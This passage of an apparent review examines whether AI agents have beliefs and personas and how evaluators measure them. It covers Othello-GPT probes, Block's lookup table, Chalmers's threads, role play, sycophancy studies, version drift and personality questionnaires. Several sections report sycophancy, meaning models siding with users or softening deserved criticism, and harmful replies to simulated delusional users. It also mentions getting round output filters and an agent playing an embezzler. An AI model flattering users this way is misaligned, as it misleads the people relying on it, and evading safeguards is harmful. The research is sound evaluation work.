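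Their central example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained a small program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, which shows that the activations carried this information. But the model might never have used it, and the probe might have computed the board state itself. So the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a square. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is much stronger evidence that it was using a representation of the board.

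However, Lin and colleagues found signs that Othello-GPT picks moves with a large collection of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, and Vafa and colleagues found that models that do well on standard tests can have incoherent internal maps. Even a perfect map of the board would not give Othello-GPT a full psychology, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it wanted to win. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Work on propositional interpretability addresses this question by trying to read beliefs and desires from a network's internals.

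Functionalists define mental states by the roles they play in a larger system. Psychofunctionalists set a stricter condition by taking those roles from the scientific study of human cognition. An agent with a very different internal design might not qualify as having mental states, however well it reasoned, which critics call chauvinism. To apply the view, an evaluator would need to compare the agent's internal processes with a detailed theory of human ones.

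### Parrots, libraries and useful fictions

The best-known sceptical objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot," a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. On this view, the model has learned only to continue text, so it reproduces statistical patterns without understanding them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that training a system to predict words does not determine what it learns in order to predict them. For example, a model would be better at continuing a physics textbook if it represented some physics. They also point to experiments like the one on Othello-GPT, which found internal structure that we would have no reason to expect on the parrot view.

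In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text has no way to connect words to things. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens to two people on separate islands exchanging messages by cable. It learns to imitate them, but when one of them describes a newly invented catapult, it has no basis for a reply. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is unclear what the octopus could represent, because it might form hypotheses about the islands as scientists do about particles they cannot see. The argument also applies to fewer systems than it once did, because many models now process images and some control robots.

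A more careful sceptical view, whose main proponent is the psychologist Alison Gopnik, treats a language model as a cultural technology that passes on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald defend this view against the objection that language models write sentences nobody has written before. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the author's original did, even if the copier started by accident. They argue that a new sentence can similarly inherit its meaning from training data. Its words have histories that lead back to human writers, and the model combines them intelligibly because it learned from intelligible combinations.

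Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem they consider much harder. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and state true facts about the person under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight," who served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Reign of Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so that reference cannot have come from the training data. Perhaps it came from the user, the developers or the reader, but they find difficulties with each option. It is simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs and intentions. One conversation is weak evidence, and they admit that much more work is needed to show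 how reliably models can do this.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the opposite conclusion. It starts from the premise that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, though it allows that readers can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the text. Lederman and Mahowald dispute the premise about intentions, so the argument cannot serve as evidence that models have no minds.

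A newer sceptical argument matters more for evaluators. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that developers train language models to reproduce the observable patterns of human conversation. A model that complains of distress learned from the writing of distressed people, so imitation is always a rival explanation for what it says. Nobody supposes that an injured animal learned to behave as if it is in pain by imitating creatures in pain. However, imitation explains only where the model's behaviour came from, not what produces it now. To imitate a good accountant on new invoices, a model may need something that works like an accountant's beliefs, though it is less clear that it would need anything like an accountant's boredom.

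Fictionalists talk about an agent's beliefs but deny that it literally has any. They treat "The agent believes the payment failed" like "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street," which is correct within the story. One objection is that stories do not usually help us predict what will happen next, while talking about an agent's beliefs often does. A fictionalist can answer that useful falsehoods are common in science. For example, engineers get good predictions by treating air as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules. An interpretationist would say that this kind of predictive success is enough for an agent's beliefs to be real. No behavioural experiment could decide between the two positions, because fictionalists and interpretationists expect the same behaviour.

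### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes a vocabulary that both sides could use. He describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it is raining. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He calls this approach quasi-interpretivism.

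The term "quasi-desire" lets people discuss an agent's behaviour without reopening the debate about whether it has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of Claude apparently wanting to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. Whatever the philosophical status of this quasi-desire, whoever runs the agent needs to know what triggered it and how to stop the emails.

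Instability is a problem here too, since a badly inconsistent system could not be interpreted even as a quasi-believer. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough, and that current models have one even if they lack quasi-beliefs on some subjects. Describing a system in these terms also doesn't settle questions that depend on more than behaviour, such as whether frustrating a quasi-desire harms anyone. Readers can easily mistake leaving open whether these states are beliefs for saying that they are only quasi-beliefs, a sceptical claim that needs an argument.

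### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour could never settle whether a system is intelligent. He imagined a judge who exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour, much as in Alan Turing's test. Because typing speed is limited, only finitely many conversations are possible in that time. Suppose programmers store every one in which the machine's replies are sensible.

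The machine then follows a simple procedure. When the judge types a remark, A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next line, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and it continues this way until the hour is over. Its replies always make sense because the programmers approved every continuation in advance. The machine might console a widow or find the error in a proof, but it only matches strings, and Block thought it had no intelligence.

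If Block is right, two systems could give the same answers to every possible series of questions even though only one of them was intelligent. Whether behaviour is intelligent would therefore depend on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He did not think the processing had to resemble a human's.

Some object that every computer owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block replied that the designers of a reasoning program do not supply each of its answers, and the program may solve problems they never thought of. Others object that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a table with one reply to each series of remarks would need 10^81 entries by the 27th turn, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block was arguing against the claim that intelligence consists in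 the capacity for sensible conversation, and a machine that is possible only in principle is still a counterexample to that claim.

The argument is a serious problem for interpretationism. By Lederman and Mahowald's standard, the machine seems to have beliefs, because an explanation in terms of beliefs is far shorter than the table and predicts sensible replies just as well. An interpretationist can accept this conclusion or add a condition that rules out lookup tables. Some hold that behaviour counts only when further background conditions are met, but they then have to look inside the system. Dispositionalists who include inner dispositions can more easily deny that the machine has beliefs, since it never draws a conclusion from anything. Stalnaker's version is more vulnerable to the argument, because he identifies inner states by their role in explaining behaviour.

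Block's argument does not show that language models are lookup tables, because a network with a trillion weights has no room for 10^81 stored replies and has to compute most of its answers. It could still have memorised answers to common questions. Nanda and colleagues watched a small network learn modular addition, in which sums wrap around as they do on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, which is what memorisation would produce. With more training it developed a general method and then dropped the memorised answers. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this result against the view that language models only memorise. The result shows that a network can learn a general method, but not how a large model answers any particular question.

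### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Whether or not behaviour is sufficient for belief, the behaviour-based views make the testable claim that a model's answers should be consistent with one another, as a believer's would be. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this claim in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by giving nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. A model might read a patient's profile and judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. It might read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judge whether one player was a werewolf. Or it might read about two conditions in a survey experiment and judge whether the first would produce the higher average result.

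Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. In three, it estimated how likely the disease (or its equivalent) was, once as a number, once on a five-point verbal scale and once by choosing a range. In the other 13, it made a decision. One of these was a plain question about whether to screen the patient. Four gave a threshold, such as screening anyone whose probability of disease was at least 20%. Four offered a bet, such as gaining 4 points if the patient had the disease and losing 1 otherwise. The last four specified how much worse it was to miss a case than to screen a healthy patient. Smolin and Wilder matched the numbers so that a 20% threshold, a 4-to-1 bet and a missed case four times as bad as a needless test all imply the same choice for someone who maximises expected value. Stating the payoffs also gave the model its preferences, which leaves its belief as the main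 unknown.

They then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind a model's 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision a, their model is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta > 0$$

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together, α and β fix the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and a larger β makes the switch sharper. If that point is 0.2, a model with a belief of 0.3 says yes 63% of the time when β is 1 and 90% of the time when β is 4.

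Smolin and Wilder estimated these values on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from a model's three likelihood reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the reports. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

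A harder test was to predict decisions in a domain and a framing not used in the fitting, and predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate. There would be little reason to expect this if z merely summarized answers to familiar prompts. The stronger models also came closer to using the threshold they were given, however the prompt expressed it, while weaker ones often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet. These results weaken the objection from instability, at least for capable models making decisions of this kind.

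In the best models, a single numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, but it was much less predictive in weak models. This is useful to know when asking a model what it thinks.

Part of the agreement may come from the cases and not from anything distinctive about the model. Almost any competent reader would rate an elderly patient with diabetes as more likely to have kidney disease, and so would give related answers to all 16 prompts. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had each of two models reason about a case several times, then questioned it from the end of each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a single case depended on which reasoning came before. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning.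 Something besides the case therefore influenced the answers, though it may have been only the text of the reasoning.

All the problems were one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact, which is a small part of what agents do. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. Block would be such a sceptic, since his machine would pass their test if its programmers had stored suitably consistent replies.

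### Consciousness

None of this settles whether an AI agent has experiences. On most theories a belief need not be conscious, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they felt anything. Schwitzgebel's theory is an exception, and some theories also tie desire to experience by treating it as a disposition to take pleasure in what is desired. Imitation is also a worse problem for consciousness, because an agent that describes a headache has produced only a description, whereas one that predicts and plans well has done more than talk about planning. *From cacophony to hierarchy* concludes that behaviour can at most establish the "quasi" version of an experience, unless one holds that consciousness consists in the behavioural profile itself.

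### Can measurement come first?

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want evaluators to start work without waiting for philosophers to agree. They warn against dismissing a system because it is not biological, which they call Artificial Mind Blindness, and against seeing a human-like mind in fluent text, which they call Artificial Mind Projection. Their alternative, Artificial Mind Discipline, is to measure behaviour and leave open whether the system has any inner experience.

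For many practical purposes this works. A hospital can test whether an assistant changes a correct answer when a senior doctor objects, and a dispositionalist and a fictionalist would interpret the results the same way. Calibration measures are equally neutral, since an agent that says it is 90% sure but is wrong half the time needs supervision whichever theory of belief is right.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin do not always follow their own rule. They write that it is unknown whether such systems have inner experience, but elsewhere that "current systems lack consciousness." They also write that a model may be suggestible "without holding beliefs." A representationalist can easily accept that, but a dispositionalist might say that a model that acts consistently on an answer until someone pressures it had a belief and lost it.

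The larger difficulty is that some of the things evaluators most want to measure are defined in terms of belief. To deceive someone, an agent has to say something it does not believe. If an agent abandons a correct answer under pressure, it may have changed its mind or may be humouring the user, and evaluators cannot tell which by counting changed answers. They could define deception in terms of quasi-beliefs and look for a mismatch between what an agent says and how it acts or bets. A representationalist would also want to know whether the network still represented the original answer while the agent denied it.

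So evaluators can measure first and judge later, but their choice of instrument affects what they will be able to judge. The profile that Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose relies on behaviour, so Block's machine would get the same scores as a person who behaved identically. That is acceptable for predicting whether an agent will follow its instructions, but using the profile to describe the agent's psychology would favour behaviour-based theories without an argument for them. Evaluators can avoid this by stating which positions a result bears on and, where the positions disagree, by also collecting evidence about the agent's internal workings.

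| Position | Evidence it calls for | Instrument that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | How the agent acts when its information and incentives vary separately | Graded tendency measures and staged scenarios |
| Dispositionalism with conscious dispositions | The same, plus evidence of experiences | No agreed instrument for the experiences |
| Interpretationism | Beliefs and desires that predict new behaviour more simply than rival explanations do | Tests that predict unseen answers or actions, including in long agent tasks |
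| Representationalism | Inner states that have content, affect behaviour and take part in reasoning | Probes and edits of activations, and edits to memory files |
| Psychofunctionalism | Internal processes that match those in a scientific theory of human cognition | Comparison of internal activity with detailed human models |
| Quasi-interpretivism | The same behaviour as for interpretationism, as evidence of quasi-beliefs only | The same prediction tests |
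| Parrot and cultural-technology views | Whether the output goes beyond what the training text can explain | New names and problems, with models whose training data is known |
| Fictionalism | Whether talk of beliefs is useful, since no behaviour would make it literally true | Prediction tests, read as tests of usefulness |
| Block's psychologism | The kind of processing that produces the behaviour | Study of internal activity, supported by tests for memorised answers |
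| Agnostic measurement | Behaviour that stays regular across prompts, pressure and time | Repeated behavioural tests combined into a profile |

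## Whose psychology is measured: the model, the character or the conversation

It is often unclear what an AI agent's beliefs and tendencies belong to. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four AI systems posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used both the API, the connection that programmers and most researchers use, and the chat websites that the public uses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was sycophantic, for example by siding with the user or softening deserved criticism, in 45.4% of cases through the API and 63.8% on the website. ChatGPT's rate rose from 63.6% to 81.6%, while DeepSeek's fell from 68.3% to 60.5%. A claim about how sycophantic Claude is therefore has to specify what "Claude" refers to, such as the model accessed through the API or the chat website.

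### The glass and the box

Voudouris and colleagues argue that the first step in measuring any disposition is to specify which system the result is supposed to describe. They give the example of a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but someone who drops the box and finds the glass whole has tested the glass and the box together. Similarly, a model may be able to write instructions for a weapon even if the filters around it stop them from reaching any user. The model keeps its disposition, while the model and filters together form a second system with a different one.

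Voudouris and colleagues think the right subject depends on the purpose of the evaluation. They want all evaluations to cover the system that users meet, but they say safety evaluations may also need to examine the bare model more thoroughly, because enough pressure can bring out harmful behaviour that the safeguards around the model normally prevent. For example, someone who finds a way round the filters is dealing with the bare model.

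An evaluator of the accounts agent can choose from at least five subjects. The first is the trained weights, which other firms' agents may share. The second is the weights together with this firm's system prompt and filters. The third is the persona, the careful bookkeeper that the training and the prompt produce. The fourth is a single conversation. The fifth is the whole product, including its payment tools and anything it has saved to a memory file.

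### Chalmers's thread

Chalmers asks what people are talking to when they talk to a language model, and leaves open whether this interlocutor has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his criteria for identifying it. The interlocutor should be a single unified system that does the processing and lasts through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent and match those we attribute to it.

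The weights fit these criteria poorly. They are an abstract set of numbers that computes nothing until a machine runs it, they don't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware fits them no better, because a data centre in New York may process one message and one in Texas the next, while a single chip handles many people's conversations at once. The virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever machines, is a more promising candidate. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a slower reasoning model, and the user still seems to be talking to the same interlocutor.

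Chalmers therefore settles on what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. He describes the instances as linked roughly by memory, because the transcript gives each new one a record of what has happened. The interlocutor is then a virtual entity tied to that thread, and it can survive a change of machine or even of model.

Beckmann and Butlin object that too little carries over when a conversation switches models. As a model processes text, it stores internal values for each word and uses them later. A different model can't use those values, so it has to compute its own from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding by Lindsey and colleagues as an example. When Claude had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it," its activations already represented "rabbit" before it began the line.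 If the service switched models after the words "His hunger," the new model would receive those two words but not the plan, and it might rhyme with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. Moving the same model to another machine matters less, because the same weights compute nearly the same values from the same transcript. They acknowledge that their objection relies on representationalism. An interpretationist could still attribute one mind to the whole conversation, as long as the behaviour in it made sense as that of one agent.

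The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any lasting interlocutor. If a patient saw a different doctor at every visit, and each doctor passed a full transcript to the next, nobody would say that the patient had had the same doctor throughout. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, answer that two copies of a model are much more alike than two doctors. If the second doctor had the same memories and dispositions as the first, the patient would have the psychological continuity that Birch says is missing. Keeling and Street also argue that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, much as players create characters together in Dungeons & Dragons. If they are right, a test in which another AI plays the user may produce a different character from the one a human user would meet.

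The thread view also changes what a test score describes. Evaluators usually start a new conversation for every question, so on this view a thousand questions go to a thousand short-lived subjects, and the score is more like the result of an opinion poll than of a personality test. To learn about one subject, an evaluator would have to ask it many questions in one conversation, where each answer can influence the next.

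Congdon raises a different difficulty. If a user tells the model to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs will reverse at once, and very little of its psychology will carry over even though the same conversation thread continues.

### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers an explanation for such reversals. The opening prompt describes a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character would. The conversation that follows can add to the description or override it, which changes the character. The paper calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra.

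Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. The chatbot is supposed to think of an object, and it answers yes or no until the player gives up. It then names, say, a teapot. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. Unless it wrote an object down in hidden reasoning, it had not chosen one before that reply. Shanahan and colleagues think the model similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than picking one at the start.

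On this view, a test result can describe both a character and how readily the system plays it. If an evaluator runs the same interview 100 times and gets a cautious character in 83 of them, each of those 83 transcripts describes that character, while the 83% rate describes how readily the system produces it after that prompt. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the simulator has a personality of its own, so neither result describes one. A user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has shown that the system can play a threatening character, but hasn't uncovered its "true authentic voice."

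Their paper is about models that have had only the first stage of training. Developers now train assistants heavily toward one character, so the default persona may be much more stable than the role-play view suggests. Beckmann and Butlin argue that some personas are stable enough to count as subjects themselves. In a small experiment, they took a conversation that had gradually led the open model Qwen 3 32B to claim to be conscious. Without changing the transcript, they edited the internal values stored for the model's own earlier replies, moving them toward those of an ordinary assistant. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the edit and a "language model" every time after it. The persona therefore depended partly on stored internal states and not just on the words of the conversation, though the experiment used only one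 model and they call the results preliminary.

For an agent with tools, the difference between playing a character and being one may not matter much. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan accepts that role play differs little from authentic behavior when an assistant makes purchases and sends emails. If an agent that manages a firm's accounts plays an embezzler and transfers the money, the firm loses as much as it would to a real embezzler.

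### A model that flatters under one prompt

A prompt can change how sycophantic a model is. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest or share money. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The baseline chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. When the researchers prompted it to be more sycophantic, the difference roughly doubled, to 59 points.

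The safest conclusion is about the model and prompt together. These are two systems, and one flatters more than the other.

Much less follows about the weights, which can produce both behaviours. Two prompts don't show how strongly the weights tend toward flattery across the prompts that developers might write. *SyPS* (2026) has a suitable design. It keeps the user's situation fixed and presents it in eight ways, including a neutral version and one with an explicit instruction to judge independently. Evaluators should also give the same prompts to other models. If the first model flattered in 70% of conversations under a warm prompt and 10% under a strict one, while another flattered in 65% and 60%, the second would have the more persistent tendency, although both flatter at similar rates under the warm prompt. Conlon and Schwardmann made part of this comparison by sending their opening messages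 to 102 other models. Their baseline chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, so a moderate tendency to flatter seems to be common among current assistants rather than peculiar to one set of weights.

The result doesn't show whether the prompt produced a different character or the usual assistant was following an instruction, like a shop worker told to compliment every customer. To tell which, an evaluator could test traits that the prompt doesn't mention. A new character might also exaggerate its own work or give way on plain facts, while an assistant that was only following instructions should keep its other habits. Beckmann and Butlin make a similar distinction between shallow roles and deeper personas. They cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that a model playing a historical figure mostly kept its internal representation of what is true, while training that made a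 model broadly malicious changed that representation more.

The evaluator could test whether a conversation has its own tendency by letting the flattery run for ten turns, then replacing the system prompt and keeping the transcript. If the flattery continued, the conversation's history would be sustaining it. Fresh conversations also differ by chance. Klem and Peters submitted every post to the chat websites three times, and on three of their four measures all three replies got the same label in only 75.8% of cases.

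A test through the API may not show whether the product behaves better or worse. Through the API, DeepSeek told both sides of the same quarrel that they were not at fault in 82.3% of cases, compared with 43.0% on its website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT in long conversations with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion or conspiracy thinking. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat window, but GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the chat window. Neither team could tell which part of the product caused the difference. A developer could find out by adding the product's prompt, memory and filters one at a time and retesting after each.

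### New versions under an old name

The system being tested can also change after the test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) gave language models the same startup pitch with different founder names and universities, and asked them how much to invest. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 favoured founders from elite universities. A year later, the same dated version, given the same prompts, still favoured them, but about four-fifths as strongly. One possible cause is version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers a model, for example through new filters or default settings. Facchini contrasts this with product drift, in which the provider retires the model or replaces it with another under the same name.

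Facchini couldn't repeat the test on the other three models from 2025 because their providers had retired two of them and the third was no longer available through the same service. All the successors also favoured elite founders, but by different amounts, and one did so mainly in deciding whether to invest at all. The bias therefore seems common to similarly trained models, though its size and form vary between versions. An old test may still be a good guide to the direction of a new model's bias, but not to its size.

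Users often can't tell when the model behind a name has changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek has offered several different models under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. All nine providers they examined offered dated or numbered versions, but only two listed which version each general name currently stood for. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model described in the safety report. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API name twice, two months apart, and the model's behaviour reversed.

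Choosing a dated version helps but doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, as the GPT-4.1 result suggests. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one fixed version's answers from June and August and found that one component of its bias had halved while another hadn't changed. A single overall score could have hidden this. Researchers who need a model that doesn't change can download one with open weights and run it themselves, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends. The weights then stay the same, but products that other companies build on them may still change.

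After an update, an evaluator should treat earlier results as predictions about the new system and repeat at least some of the tests. The evaluator also needs to know how much answers vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which the same version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, asked a second time, changed its answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time respectively. A difference of that size between two versions would not be evidence of change. A larger one would show that behaviour had changed, but whether the subject had changed depends on what the evaluator chose to measure. If an update arrives in the middle of a conversation, Chalmers would say that the user is still talking to the same interlocutor, while Beckmann and Butlin would say that the new weights make it a different one.

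## Asking the model: personality questionnaires and clinical interviews

Once evaluators have decided which system they are studying, the quickest way to learn about its tendencies is to ask it. A questionnaire takes minutes, while a good set of realistic tasks can take months to build. Psychologists have also spent decades refining questionnaires for people, so researchers have given language models tests of personality, morality and prejudice. Some have also interviewed models at length, much as a psychiatrist interviews a patient.

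### How a model takes a personality test

The most common questionnaires measure the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use to describe human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious or upset). Each item is a short statement about oneself, which the respondent rates from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* describes a typical procedure for models. The researchers present the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, eight to ten per trait, one at a time and tell the model to reply with a number. If it writes anything else, they ask again. They repeat the whole test 20 times because a model's answers vary by chance.

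The evaluator scores a trait mostly by averaging the answers to its items. Some items describe the opposite of the trait, so the evaluator reverses those answers by subtracting them from 6. Suppose the accounts agent gives 5 to a statement that it does a thorough job, 4 to one that it is reliable and 2 to one that it can be careless. The 2 becomes a 4, and the agent's conscientiousness score on these items is 13/3, or about 4.3.

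Reversed items are meant to catch respondents who agree with everything, but a trait score can hide the problem. An agent that answered 5 out of 5 to every item would score 3 on any trait with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, and an evaluator might conclude that it had a moderate personality. Models sometimes do answer this way. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites work by Sühr and colleagues in which models agreed that they were extroverts and also that they were introverts.

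### Whether the scores repeat

Models' scores are fairly reliable when evaluators repeat the same questions. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports on a study in which Sophie Körner and colleagues questioned seven models in German, ten times each, and compared them with 70 people. The models described themselves fairly consistently, and as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

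Models' questionnaire answers can change when evaluators alter details that should not matter. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least three-quarters of the answers unchanged for most models. Rewording the items usually changed no more answers than it did among 150 American volunteers. But many models answered differently when the answer options were reversed, so that the list began with "strongly agree". Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Reversing the options has little effect on people, so these models were probably choosing partly by position.

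The language of the test also affects the results. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report on a study in *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers in China gave five chatbots a 60-item Big Five test in English and Chinese, repeating each version 30 times. GPT-4o scored 4.74 for openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.38 in English and 4.81 in Chinese. A translation that lowered every model's openness score could not explain both changes. Which of the two models scored as more open also depended on the language, so an evaluator comparing them would have to specify it.

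A reliable score can still be misleading. A model could score consistently high on conscientiousness only because it can identify the answer that sounds best. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* describes a study in which models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 scored high on traits that people generally admire, such as conscientiousness, and low on neuroticism. The effect was stronger in newer and larger models. People also flatter themselves on personality tests, but a model may have been trained on the test itself, since the items of the Big Five Inventory appear word for word in text collected from the web. Lin warns that the model's answers may then come from memorised associations.

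### Whether the answers form the expected pattern

People who say they are talkative usually also say they are outgoing. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such correlations between answers with a small number of underlying dimensions. When psychologists apply it to human answers to Big Five questionnaires, they typically find five. If a model's answers do not group in this way, there is little reason to average them into five trait scores.

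Jung and colleagues summarise two attempts to find the human pattern of factors in models, by Peereboom and colleagues and by Sühr and colleagues. Both teams found arbitrary factors that did not match the human ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who reports a model's "extraversion", because the items meant to measure it may have nothing in common except that they measure extraversion in people.

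However, factor analysis needs a sample of respondents who differ from one another, and nobody knows what the right sample is for a language model. Repeated runs of one model differ mainly by chance. There are few different models, and they are often similar. Researchers can have one model play many characters, but the results may depend on which characters they choose. Jung and colleagues treat each model as a single individual and did no factor analysis of their own because they think its assumptions don't hold.

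Serapio-García and colleagues chose to test characters, and their study is the best case for questionnaires. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) calls their test the first scientifically validated personality test for popular chatbots. The team tested 18 models with two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and a 300-item test of the same traits. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* explains that the researchers used the same set of prompts with both, so they could check whether extraversion scores on one test correlated more strongly with extraversion scores on the other than with scores for the other four traits. They also avoided a mistake in earlier studies, which had given the model a whole questionnaire at once and so let each answer influence the next. According to Jung and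 colleagues, the test was reliable and valid for 8 of the 18 models.

This is good evidence that the scores are not just noise, at least for those eight. But most of the measured differences came from character descriptions in the prompts. If a prompt describes a shy librarian, a capable model will give shy answers on both tests, as would a novelist filling in the forms for that character. The study shows that some models can portray a personality consistently when a prompt describes one, but an evaluator of the accounts agent wants to know about tendencies that nobody wrote into the prompt.

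*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports good validity, this time for older models answering a survey about product recommendations on Amazon. To get varied answers, the researchers began each survey with a random answer to a random question, then had the model continue with all the earlier answers in view. If the first answer says that recommendations are useful, the model is likely to answer the other questions about usefulness similarly. The method may therefore have produced some of the coherence that the researchers counted as validity.

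Lin thinks even good statistics would not be enough. He uses a causal definition of validity, proposed by Borsboom and colleagues in 2004, under which a test measures an attribute only if the respondent has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model may output "agree" for an item about worrying about the future, but human anxiety requires a lasting self, an experience of time and a body that can come to harm. Nobody has established that a language model has these. Evidence that a test is valid for people does not carry over to a different kind of respondent.

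Lin wants researchers to develop computational analogues of psychological concepts. An analogue keeps the concept's role in a theory but allows for a different mechanism. For example, an analogue of anxiety for the accounts agent might be a tendency to recheck its work more often after a warning about errors. An evaluator could measure this tendency without asking the agent how it feels.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

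A manager deciding whether to trust an agent may not care about its factor structure if its answers predict what it will do. Jung and colleagues tested whether they do by pairing each questionnaire with a realistic task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were otherwise identical. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

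Scores on the different questionnaires correlated much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with behaviour on the tasks were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women emphasised qualities such as warmth and generosity.

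Safety training may explain the mismatch. Developers train models to reject statements such as "Women are too easily offended", which obviously test for prejudice, but a request for a reference letter doesn't look like a test. The comparison also has weaknesses. Praise for someone's warmth is only indirect evidence of sexism, and the comparison covered just 16 models, with one task for each questionnaire. These weaknesses make the exact correlations doubtful, but they are not evidence that the questionnaires predict behaviour.

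### General traits and specific intentions

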